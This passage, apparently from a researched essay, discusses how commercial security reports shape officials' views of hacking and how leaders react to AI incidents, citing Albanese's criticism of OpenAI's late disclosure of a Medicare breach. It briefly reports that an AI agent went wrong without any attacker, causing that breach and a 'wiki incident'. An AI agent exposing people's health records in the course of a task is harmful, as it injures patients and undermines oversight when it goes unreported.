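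Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that vendors also influence officials and academics, because commercial reports are often the only data on hacking they have. They point to Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which surprised many experts. Those experts had expected sabotage and large-scale spying, which commercial reports covered most. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the experts' surprise and did not test what the experts had read. Intelligence agencies also have their own secret sources.

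The strongest recent reaction from a political leader did not involve a security vendor. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Policymakers can evidently pay attention when an agent goes wrong without an attacker, provided somebody tells them. Companies in the United States may have no duty to tell them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) after the wiki incident that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".
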